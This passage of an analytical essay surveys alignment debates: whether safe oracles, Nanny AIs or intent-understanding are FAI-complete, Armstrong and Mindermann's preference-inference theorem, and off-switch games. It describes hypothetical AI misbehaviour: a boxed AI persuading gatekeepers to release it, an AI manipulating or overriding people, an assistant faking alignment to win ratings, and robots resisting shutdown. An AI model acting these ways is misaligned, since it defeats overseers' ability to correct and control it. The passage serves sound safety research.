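Karnofsky answered in the comments that a fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about it, without choosing its words to achieve anything. People would examine the plan, adjust the program and repeat until they were satisfied. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's predictions combine an enormous number of programs and that nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. He doubted that any fixed procedure could turn such a plan into something people understand. AIXI also cannot represent a goal about the outside world, only goals about the data it receives.

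These are strong reasons to think that a superhuman tool would be difficult to build and risky to use. But they don't establish equivalence, and Yudkowsky did not quite claim that they did. He wrote that the insights required for the two projects overlap hugely, and that he would want mostly the same team for either. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that a specialist who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not do the same for bananas. The specialist's skills do carry over, but a finished program for selling oranges would not sell bananas. Shared skills are evidence that two projects are about equally difficult, but they are not enough to show FAI-completeness.

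Karnofsky partly agreed with the argument from use. He thought a general tool could help so much with designing a Friendly AI that it would make earlier work on the theory "moot". Yudkowsky took the tool's usefulness for this purpose as a sign that it must be very hard to build, while Karnofsky took it as a reason to build the tool first. A reduction from Friendly AI to a safe tool is compatible with both views. It implies that the tool is at least as hard to build as Friendly AI, but someone confident that the tool is feasible can conclude that Friendly AI is easier than it looked.

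Requiring a person to approve each plan may not provide much protection. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader imagined a user who asks a tool for peace on earth and presses Enter to approve its plan. Two years later, only crickets can be heard, presumably because the plan killed everyone. If the user cannot tell what a plan will do, a tool that misunderstands the request can be as dangerous as an agent that makes the same mistake.

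### Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles

In March 2012, two months before Karnofsky's criticism, Luke Muehlhauser argued that every type of oracle is either unsafe or FAI-complete. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which built on a draft by Daniel Dewey, divided oracles into those with goals and those without, and counted only those with goals as true AIs.

| Type | What it does | Objection |
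|---|---|---|
| True oracular AI | Pursues the goal of answering questions | Safe only if its goals fully match human goals |
| Advisor | Gathers data and works out what people ought to do | Needs a complete account of human values |
| Question-answerer | Gathers data and answers a particular question | Hard to separate from an advisor, and its answers may be unsafe |
| Predictor | Turns data into probabilities for future data | May come to pursue goals, and its predictions influence people |

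LessWrong applies the term FAI-complete only to the true oracular AI and the advisor. The taxonomy describes dangers for the other two types, but being dangerous does not make a system equivalent to a Friendly AI.

The case against a true oracular AI is that its answers alone could deeply affect the world. It would therefore need a full specification of human values, and anyone with that specification could build a Friendly AI instead. This argument assumes that the answers could be safe only if the oracle's goals fully matched human values. An oracle that only solves equations, and has no information about the people who read its answers, might be safe without such goals.

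The argument about advisors is stronger, because the question "What ought we to do?" is directly about values. To state it formally, someone would need a complete description of human values or a method for finding one. To answer it, the advisor would also need a full theory of how to choose actions. But people could ask a narrower question, such as which of three options best serves a goal they describe. They would then supply the values, and the advisor would need to understand the consequences of each option. However, they might leave something important out of the goal.

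A predictor can face a choice that depends on values even when it is only asked for a forecast. Suppose a trusted predictor must say whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to make. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) points out that asking the oracle to choose the better outcome for humanity would bring back the problem that oracles were supposed to avoid.

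The proposed solution is a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own prediction when it chooses what to predict. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one prediction is valid and it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Such an oracle, if it could be built, would be a counterexample to the claim that every safe oracle must hold human values. Its predictions would be less useful in cases like the bank, because they would describe what happens when nobody hears them.

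Whether training produces such a system is a separate question. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022), one reader objected that a real predictor is a model that developers fit to past observations and then use to extrapolate, not an agent trapped in a box. The reply was that the best-fitting model may be one that reasons about how to achieve goals, because such reasoning works on so many problems. This danger is possible but not proven, since a model that fits the data well could work in many other ways.

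### The Nanny AI

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the Nanny AI to give people time to understand much more advanced AI before it arrived. As LessWrong describes the proposal, the delay could be temporary or permanent. Muehlhauser and Salamon's reply, that building one could take everything that Friendly AI takes, comes from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is:

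1. To stop everyone from building a more advanced AI, the Nanny AI must be able to detect and overpower people anywhere in the world.
2. People could not reliably correct an AI with that much power.
3. An AI that people cannot correct is safe only if it holds the whole of human values.
4. Therefore, a safe Nanny AI is FAI-complete.

Unlike the main argument about oracles, this is an argument from construction. A Nanny AI is meant to prevent things, so nobody can get a Friendly AI from it just by asking a question. It might give researchers time to develop one themselves.

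The argument from construction is more convincing for a Nanny AI than for an oracle, because a Nanny AI has to act and cannot do its job from inside a box. It would also have to weigh prevention against other things people care about. It could stop AI research by destroying every computer or imprisoning every programmer, and its builders would have to rule out all such methods in advance.

Even so, ruling out unacceptable methods might require knowing much less than the whole of human values. A police force can know what it must not do to suspects without knowing what would make their lives go well. How much the Nanny AI has to know probably depends on how long it stays in charge. One that reliably shut itself down after twenty years would leave most decisions about the future to people, whereas one that held back progress forever would be deciding what kind of civilisation humanity can have,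 and mistakes in its values would be permanent. The third premise is therefore more plausible for a permanent Nanny AI than for a temporary one, although a temporary one still depends on its builders' ability to make it give up power.

It is easier to show the reverse, that a sufficiently powerful Friendly AI would be enough to solve the guardian problem. One reader in the discussion of Karnofsky's objection summarised the institute's position as a plan to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to prevent any rival from gaining similar power. Such an AI would already do a Nanny AI's job. But this does not establish Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim that solving the guardian problem could require everything that Friendly AI requires.

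### How much safety an oracle adds

Boxing an oracle, or cutting off its physical and electronic access to the outside world, is not enough to make it safe, because it still communicates with people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts that Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five experiments and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing him in three. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. It could also offer a useful invention with a hidden danger, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

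In the abstract of their paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but would remain potentially dangerous. LessWrong reports their view as being that oracles are "probably" safer, and the companion paper calls them "strictly safer". These claims differ in strength, but in all three safety is a matter of degree. A box closes off some ways of causing harm, random checks may catch an oracle in a lie, and better motives reduce the chance that it will try to escape. The companion paper accepts that complete control over an oracle's motives would amount to Friendly AI, but argues that partial control is worth having when combined with other precautions.

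This is a good reply to the advice people might draw from FAI-completeness, which is to ignore oracles and work only on a full Friendly AI. LessWrong adds the caveat that even if every safe design is FAI-complete, a Friendly AI that acts freely in the world need not be easier to build than the limited designs. Equivalence would mean that building a safe oracle requires solving the same theoretical problem, but builders who had solved it might still prefer to start with an oracle in case they had made a mistake.

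Part of the disagreement is again about what "Friendly" means. In a note to their paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom use "Friendliness" for whatever constraints keep a superintelligent system from harming humans. A safe superintelligent oracle is therefore Friendly by their definition, whether or not it holds human values.

### From answering questions to acting

Large language models provide some evidence about these proposals that nobody had in 2012. Developers first train a model to predict text, which makes it a predictor in Muehlhauser's sense. They then train it further to answer questions, and people ask it about almost any subject. Anyone can type in Yudkowsky's question about the code of an AI that always does the right thing and get a reply, but nobody has yet obtained a Friendly AI this way. The argument from use applies only to a system that answers the question correctly,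 not to one that merely accepts it.

Karnofsky was right that a general and useful system could begin as something close to a tool. Early chatbots only produced text for people to read. They also did not become capable by rewriting their own code, which was one of the things Yudkowsky (2008) had argued an oracle would need goals to do. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes (2019) had argued for more research on such systems, while accepting that nobody knew how to build a safe one at the level of AGI. He later noted that the post no longer reflected his thinking. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also questioned imagining advanced AI as a single agent with goals, and proposed thinking of general intelligence as a collection of AI services.

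However, these systems are less transparent than the tool Karnofsky had in mind. His tool would score possible actions in a separate step, and people could inspect the scores. A language model generates its answer a piece at a time, and its network contains no readable list of options. If asked to explain an answer, it generates more text from the same network, which may not describe how the model reached the answer.

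Language models have also become practical advisors without a complete formal account of human values. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends, in ordinary language, that an AI advisor raise important considerations openly, disagree with users when necessary and avoid manipulating them. An advisor can be useful without a formal account because its users can ask someone else or ignore the advice, so it doesn't have to be right about everything. Muehlhauser's objection applies to an advisor whose answers people would follow without question, and current advisors don't show that anyone could make such an advisor safe.

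Developers then turned question-answering models into agents with little more than a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, another program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. In Karnofsky's terms, this replaces the step that displays an action with one that executes it. Several readers had predicted this in the 2012 discussion of his objection, arguing that people could easily turn tools into agents and would want to because agents are faster and more useful.

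The whole system can pursue a goal even if the model inside the loop has not acquired goals of its own. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* similarly points out that a predictor can produce goal-directed behaviour by predicting what a goal-seeking agent would do. Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful oracle must have goals may therefore be right about the system people build from a model, even if it is wrong about the model itself.

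Adding a loop that automatically carries out a tool's plans turns the tool into an agent. This simple conversion resembles a reduction, but it carries over only the system's abilities. A question-answering system may be safe because a person reads each plan before anything happens, and the loop removes that person. So the ease of turning tools into agents does not show that a safe tool requires Friendly AI. However, anyone who relies on tools for safety also has to stop people from adding the loop.

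## Whether understanding human intentions is enough

An AI agent acts before anyone has read its plan, so much depends on how it interprets its instructions. Language models usually grasp what an instruction means rather than taking it literally, which many people find reassuring. The commenter who used *Bruce Almighty* as an example thought that getting an AI to understand people's intentions decently well seemed FAI-complete, if "Friendly AI" is defined broadly. If he was right, anyone who has achieved that understanding has mostly solved the problem of making AI safe.

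### From understanding to safety

Suppose a shop manager tells an AI to bring the number of customer complaints down to zero. She wants happier customers. The AI could reach zero by improving the service, or by deleting the complaints form from the website. Before we can say "the AI understands what she means, so she is safe", four things have to be true:

1. **Understanding:** the AI can work out that she wants happier customers.
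2. **Timing:** it can do this by the time its builders set its goals, and in a form they can use.
3. **Aim:** its goals refer to what she means, and not to the number of complaints or to whether she looks pleased.
4. **Persistence:** it goes on acting on what she means in situations unlike those in which its builders trained and tested it.

An agent can understand what people want without aiming at it, and it can serve them well only until it has the chance to do otherwise. A con artist often understands what his victims want better than their friends do, but he aims at something else. A clerk may serve a company honestly for years, then start stealing when he gets the keys to the safe.

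### Sincerity and the order of events

The 2012 post *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?* treats making an AI want to follow human intentions as the easy part. It argues that people often don't want to follow each other's commands because evolution made them selfish and inclined to favour their relatives. Laws and contracts need careful wording because they have to bind people who would rather not comply. AIs do not share this evolutionary history, so the post expects programmers to be able to make them sincere. Its main concern is an AI with the wrong mix of abilities, such as one that is superhuman at hacking and planning wars but worse than a person at understanding what people want.

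Removing selfishness from an AI takes away one reason to disobey without giving it a reason to obey. A calculator, for example, is neither selfish nor trying to help anyone. Programmers still have to give the AI an aim that refers to what people mean, and the post does not explain how.

The post acknowledges that programmers may have to give an AI its commands before it can understand them. It doubts that this explains the disaster in Yudkowsky's story, since that AI understood its 107 precautions. But a programmer might have written the precautions as separate rules while the AI was still too simple to understand a general instruction to reprogram itself as people would wish.

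### How much a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the aim. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user might set a 99% chance of a reset if a coin lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. Only 1 in 100 heads then avoids a reset, compared with 99 in 100 tails, so the odds in favour of tails go from even to 99 to 1.

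In Yudkowsky's example, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not accept English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body away from the centre, as he specified. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each condition he adds rules out one bad outcome but leaves many others. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

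The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story is not evidence of whether a clever AI would understand the wish. Yudkowsky insisted on this in a note he added in May 2024, writing that the essay is about how much information an AI's goals would have to contain, not about what a superintelligence would be unable to predict.

A genie might not need to contain all the values behind a wish, because a goal can refer to something without spelling it out. "The tallest person in the room" identifies someone without naming them. The short goal "do what the manager means" could stand in for her whole morality, if the AI can reliably find out what she means and its builders can give it that goal.

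### Loosemore and Bensinger

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that stories about literal-minded superintelligences contradict themselves. In one such story, programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI so confused about human language would be just as confused about electricity and weapons, so it could never have become powerful enough to be a threat.

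This is a good argument that a dangerous AI would understand people, but it does not show that such an AI would be safe. The AI in the story may know that nobody wanted the drips and install them anyway, because its goal refers to pleasure and not to what the programmers intended.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, gave this answer in 2013 and summed it up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". As Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal it has and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what its makers intended.

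Bensinger's main argument was about timing. He imagined that builders start with a "seed" AI, which improves itself until it is superintelligent. They write the seed's goals when neither they nor the seed can specify precisely what people value. The resulting superintelligence will understand their mistake, but its own goals will give it no reason to correct it. Telling the seed to adopt better goals once it is clever enough does not solve this, since the builders must first define "better" in terms the seed can use.

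He also doubted that understanding what people mean is easier than understanding what they value. Working out what sentences mean might be thousands of separate problems, and might require knowing what the speaker values.

Bensinger accepted that code which made an AI reliably pursue its programmers' true intentions would be enough, but he counted writing that code as solving Friendly AI rather than avoiding it. In his view, the FAI-complete problem is giving an AI a lasting goal that refers to people's intentions. Even an unfriendly superintelligence, he held, would understand those intentions.

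His timing argument assumes a seed AI, which starts out simple and improves itself. If an AI instead understands language long before it becomes powerful, its builders can use that understanding while they are still setting its goals.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Language models did develop in that order, and Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that people at MIRI should therefore think alignment is easier than they had thought. His post distinguishes between building an AI that understands human values and solving what MIRI called the value identification problem, which means having a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, since it might lie or stay silent.

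Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one. It answered ethical questions nearly as sensibly as an average person, and it generally did what users meant even when their literal words suggested something else. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them, although many readers thought he had claimed the latter.

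Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such tasks. He also quoted Bensinger's admission that neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

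Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, getting human values into an AI's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting them into its preferences is hard. Barnett's point was that people now had a usable source of moral judgements before superintelligence, while it could still influence how they build one, so Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett had not made.

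Another participant asked what follows if that is true. Complex values are hard to get into an AI's goals because they take so much information to specify, but "ask GPT what is good" takes very little. A critic answered that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders replied that a stranger would lack context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself. These advantages improve the advice, but the AI must still have a goal that refers to the advice in the right way.

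Yudkowsky explained in 2024 why that is difficult. Any judge of outcomes has to exist physically, whether it is a person pressing a button or a program on a computer. If the AI's goal is to get the judge's approval, it can succeed by drugging the person or taking control of the button. Barnett was more optimistic. He thought judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people could use limited AI tools to help check a stronger system without losing control of it.

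Soares raised a different objection, that we could build an AI that answers ethical dilemmas as well as a person and still not know which goals are safe to pursue with superhuman ability. A judge that wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand will almost certainly reject a single bad plan. But an AI that searches a million bad plans for ones the judge will approve will find about a thousand, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

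Yudkowsky saw a small reason for hope in language models, since AIs might think in sentences people can read, but a much larger reason for pessimism in deep learning itself, because nobody understands what goes on inside the networks. He also thought that the most useful things to put into an AI's goals were ideas like corrigibility and low impact, which models could not learn from ordinary human life because people do not have those values. Another reader pointed out that people do write about them.

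In a later comment on his own post, Barnett restated his main point more simply, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This concerns what the models do as well as what they know, so it is some evidence about their aims. Vojta Kovarik, who largely sided with MIRI, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences but doubted that powerful ones would do so robustly. They would need to have no competing goals, apply the right goal in new circumstances, and keep doing so over long runs with much more ability. One thing that would change his mind is a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without input and output filters.

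The table shows roughly where each writer stood.

| Writer | Understanding | Timing | Aim | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 post | Needed, and may be the hard part | Possible obstacle | Easy | Open question |
| Loosemore | Comes with power | Present throughout development | Follows from understanding | Follows from understanding |
| Yudkowsky | Comes with superintelligence | Came earlier than he expected | Hard | Hard |
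| Bensinger | Comes with superintelligence | Too late for a seed AI | Hard | Hard |
| Barnett | Nearly human-level in GPT-4 | Early enough to be useful | Encouraging behaviour | Uncertain |

One reader asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not hold them itself. That is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's side, but it is also a problem for Barnett's, because good behaviour may not show that a model has the right preferences either.

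### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a limit on what anyone can learn about people's preferences from their behaviour alone. The paper considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches people to learn what they want. Most versions assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. If a man stays up too late every night, an AI that makes this assumption will conclude that he likes being tired.

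To allow for such mistakes, the AI has to infer the person's reward function R and planner p at once. The reward function gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

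Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the AI already knows the person's whole policy. It can predict everything the person will ever do, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

Suppose a woman can choose tea or coffee and always chooses tea. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
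| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

All three explanations fit her choices perfectly. If the AI accepts the rational one, it will bring her tea, but if it accepts the anti-rational one, it will conclude that she has always wanted coffee and kept choosing the wrong drink, and it will try to help by bringing her coffee.

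The paper's first theorem generalises this to any behaviour and any reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Being cautious does not help much. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best reward a person could have received and the reward that the policy gives her. If the woman prefers tea and gets coffee, her regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum here. An AI that knows nothing about her preferences could toss a coin. Her expected reward is then 0 and her expected regret is 1, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the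 maximum.

### Why simplicity does not help

According to the paper, Occam's razor surprisingly does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, even though that explanation seems silly. Scientists rely on this preference for simple theories to choose among the infinitely many that fit any set of data.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. They define the negative of a planner, written −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now apply the negative planner to the negative reward function:

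(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other. If the true description of a person's biases and desires is a million symbols long, a description in which she wants the opposite of everything is only a few symbols longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell which one is true.

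The true description does not even seem to be among the simplest. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent explanation is almost as simple as the policy, because it adds only a short instruction to ignore the rewards. Another very simple explanation makes the person perfectly rational and gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

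A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must separate what people want from the mistakes they make. One source of mistakes is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The AI can already predict her behaviour, so these details make the explanation longer without improving its predictions, and Occam's razor therefore counts against it.

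Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. This excludes, for example, a language designed so that the correct account of human desires is the single symbol "0". They conjecture, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is more complicated. They support this with examples like anchoring and with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating desires from mistakes. They also consider measures of complexity that include a program's running time, and find the same difficulty.

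### The assumptions that inference needs

People constantly infer each other's desires and often agree, so they must be relying on something besides observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra beliefs normative assumptions, and they concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One such assumption is that people usually succeed at getting a drink they like, which is enough to rule out the anti-rational tea drinker. No observation could establish this assumption, because the AI would need it to interpret the observation.

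Looking inside a person's head might help, but only with further assumptions. The paper's example is a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, a full house with three kings. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting as if he had it. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two desires are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet.

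Reading Alice's decision procedure might show which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and bets if it is below 50%. But this works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so somebody would first have to work out what each part represents.

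The theorem shows that an AI cannot discover what people want merely by becoming better at prediction, because even perfect prediction of human behaviour leaves every reward function possible. Learning human values may still be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann write that there is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a few modest assumptions plus plenty of data will be enough.

### Whether human text supplies the assumptions

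Language models learn from what people write about their intentions. Someone who writes "I meant to stop smoking, but I gave in" is separating a desire from a mistake, which an AI could not do just by watching that person smoke. Human writing contains a vast number of such remarks, so a model that predicts it well must learn how people usually explain one another. If asked whether the smoker wants to stop, the model will give the answer most people would give.

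Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. A thoroughly anti-rational person might write "I want tea" because she wants coffee and always picks the worst way to get it. To learn anything about desires from text, we have to assume that people often mean what they write. Text alone cannot justify this assumption, but it is easy to make, and builders make it whenever they treat a model's account of what people want as correct.

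Human text therefore seems to supply most of what is missing for ordinary requests, and the quality of GPT-4's answers supports this. Text helps less where people's assumptions conflict. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions, and other research in which changing the order of questions changed what people said about their values. These differences hardly matter to the shop manager, since nobody thinks she wanted the complaints form deleted, but they matter a great deal if an AI has to work out the kind of future that people would want on reflection. Text contains many incompatible answers to that question and no agreed way to choose between them.

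A superintelligence might also have options that nobody has described. Human concepts such as "consent" or "harm" may not clearly apply to those options, in which case even a perfect model of what people have written would not contain an answer.

### Serving the preferences and overruling the person

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how an AI can go wrong even if it has correctly inferred a person's reward function and aims to maximize her reward. The AI in the appendix can either leave the person alone or override her, for example by manipulation or drugs, so that she acts exactly as the AI chooses.

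The woman is forgetful and puts things off, so on her own she might achieve 7 of a possible 10 points. The AI could get her all 10 by taking over her decisions. An AI with this aim will therefore override everyone, because no one is perfectly rational.

It may do so even to a perfectly rational person if it is slightly unsure what counts as her real desire. Suppose she gets 10 points when left alone. The AI could give her a new craving that is very easy to satisfy, worth 1,000 points if the craving counts as what she really wants. By her old desires, the result is worth only 5 points. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the craving counts, the expected value of overriding her is:

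0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95

This is more than 10, so the AI overrides her, although it is 99% sure that she would hate it.

One could object that the woman's real preferences include running her own life, so an AI that overlooks this has not inferred them correctly. That seems right, and the paper acknowledges that its model does not capture self-determination. But then predicting how she would rate different outcomes is not enough, because the AI's aim must also account for how she wants decisions made. An AI that follows her instructions may treat her very differently from one that maximises her welfare, even if both understand her equally well.

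### Judging an AI by what it does

The theorem applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown, so it also limits what people can learn about an AI from its behaviour. For example, one AI shop assistant might aim to do what the manager means, while another aims to get good ratings from its developers and has worked out that they give good ratings for doing what managers mean. Both improve the service and leave the complaints form alone in every test. They will behave differently only when getting a good rating and following the manager's wishes require different actions, which might first happen in a situation that nobody tested.

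A defender of MIRI's position gave a general reason to expect this difference between knowledge and goals. Contact with reality corrects an AI's false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably also reason badly about chemistry or economics, so training it to be good at many things pushes it towards true beliefs about everything, including people. Nothing similar pushes it towards caring about people, since an AI that cares about something else can be just as good at chemistry.

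A critic replied that training corrects bad behaviour as well as false beliefs. Developers can reward a model for considerate actions in as many examples as they like, and the corrections become more detailed as the model improves. For instance, a model that has learned never to lie can then learn that lying to protect someone from a murderer is acceptable. This is a sound point about behaviour during training, and it helps explain why current models are usually considerate. But an assistant that only wants good ratings responds to the same corrections in the same way and gets the same scores.

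When a system acts against its user's wishes, the user can check whether it misunderstood them. If the AI deletes the complaints form, the manager can ask it, or a fresh copy of it, whether she would have wanted that. If it correctly answers that she would not, it understood her wishes and did not act on them. More intelligence would not obviously fix this failure, and might make it harder to notice.

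Experience with language models suggests that failures of aim are a practical concern. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats them as failures of inner alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose, as opposed to choosing a good goal. It reports that the main inner alignment problem in practice so far has been misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a character with bad aims. A model that has learned to predict all kinds of writers can imitate a malicious one as readily as a helpful one, and it may understand the user equally well in either role.

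The same essay also argues that training a network purely to predict has continued to produce predictors, not agents with goals, even as scale has increased substantially. It therefore lowers its estimate for this danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. If that is right, a model can learn to understand people without also acquiring harmful goals, and its aims would depend mostly on what developers do to it afterwards.

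### What comes with capability

Understanding what people mean seems to come with capability, at least for ordinary requests. Loosemore, Yudkowsky and Barnett all expected this, and GPT-4 is evidence that they were right. But according to the theorem, prediction alone would never be enough. Models also needed people's explanations of one another, which they got because developers happened to train them on text.

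Whether an AI understands human intentions in time depends on the order in which its abilities develop. Bensinger's seed AI would have learned what people mean too late for its developers to use that understanding. Language models learned it while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain them, which is probably the most important way the situation turned out better than MIRI expected.

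Developers have to train a system to have an aim that refers to people's intentions, because capability alone does not supply one. Current models' behaviour suggests that developers often succeed well enough for everyday use. Capability does not ensure that the aim will last either. Greater capability may even make it less likely to last, because a more capable system meets more unfamiliar situations and is better at finding the mistakes of whoever is judging it. As the example of the two shop assistants shows, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that the aim will last.

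Understanding human intentions is not FAI-complete, even if FAI is defined broadly as an AI that is safe for its operator. Developers would still have to give a system that understands people an aim and ensure that it keeps that aim, which is most of the work of making it safe.

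## Whether other alignment problems reduce to one another

Understanding people's intentions does not give an AI the aim of serving them, but other pairs of subproblems may be more closely linked. For example, an AI that learns people's values might accept correction as a result, and an AI that accepts correction might help people with everything else. The word "equivalent" can cover three different relations between such problems:

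- **Containment:** a solution to one problem includes a solution to another, or becomes one after a simple conversion. A machine that can multiply any two numbers can also square a number.
- **Help:** a solution to one problem makes it easier for people to solve another later. Better microscopes helped biologists discover which germs cause diseases, but a microscope doesn't cure anyone.
- **Shared cause:** two problems have the same source. Two houses may lose power because of one broken cable, but a generator in one house leaves the other dark.

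Reducing one alignment problem to another shows that a solution to the second would contain a solution to the first. The claim that solving one alignment subproblem solves them all requires the same containment. If solving one problem only helps with another, the second still requires further work, which may fail or come too late. A shared cause matters only if people can repair the cause itself.

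### Does learning values bring corrigibility?

An AI that is still learning what people want has a reason to let them correct it, because they know something it doesn't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues study this idea through assistance games, in which a person and a robot share the goal of maximising the person's utility, but the robot has to infer the person's preferences from their behaviour. The 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire, and the children's mother blocks the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed program ignores her, whereas a robot in an assistance game concludes that she does not want the trip.

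*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to shutdown. A robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, switching the robot off is worth 0, and the robot is 60% sure that the plan is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

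The result changes if the person makes mistakes. The table continues the example, with "accuracy" as the person's chance of making the right decision.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Person's accuracy | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 70% | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| 90% | 100% | 8 | 9 | Wait |
| 90% | 70% | 8 | 6 | Act |

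In this example, a robot that favours the plan should wait only if the person's accuracy is higher than the robot's confidence. That is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning lets a robot ignore an adult if it wrongly believes it knows better.

Later work found more ways for deference to fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmers' errors in the reward function can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information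 can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

### Fully updated deference

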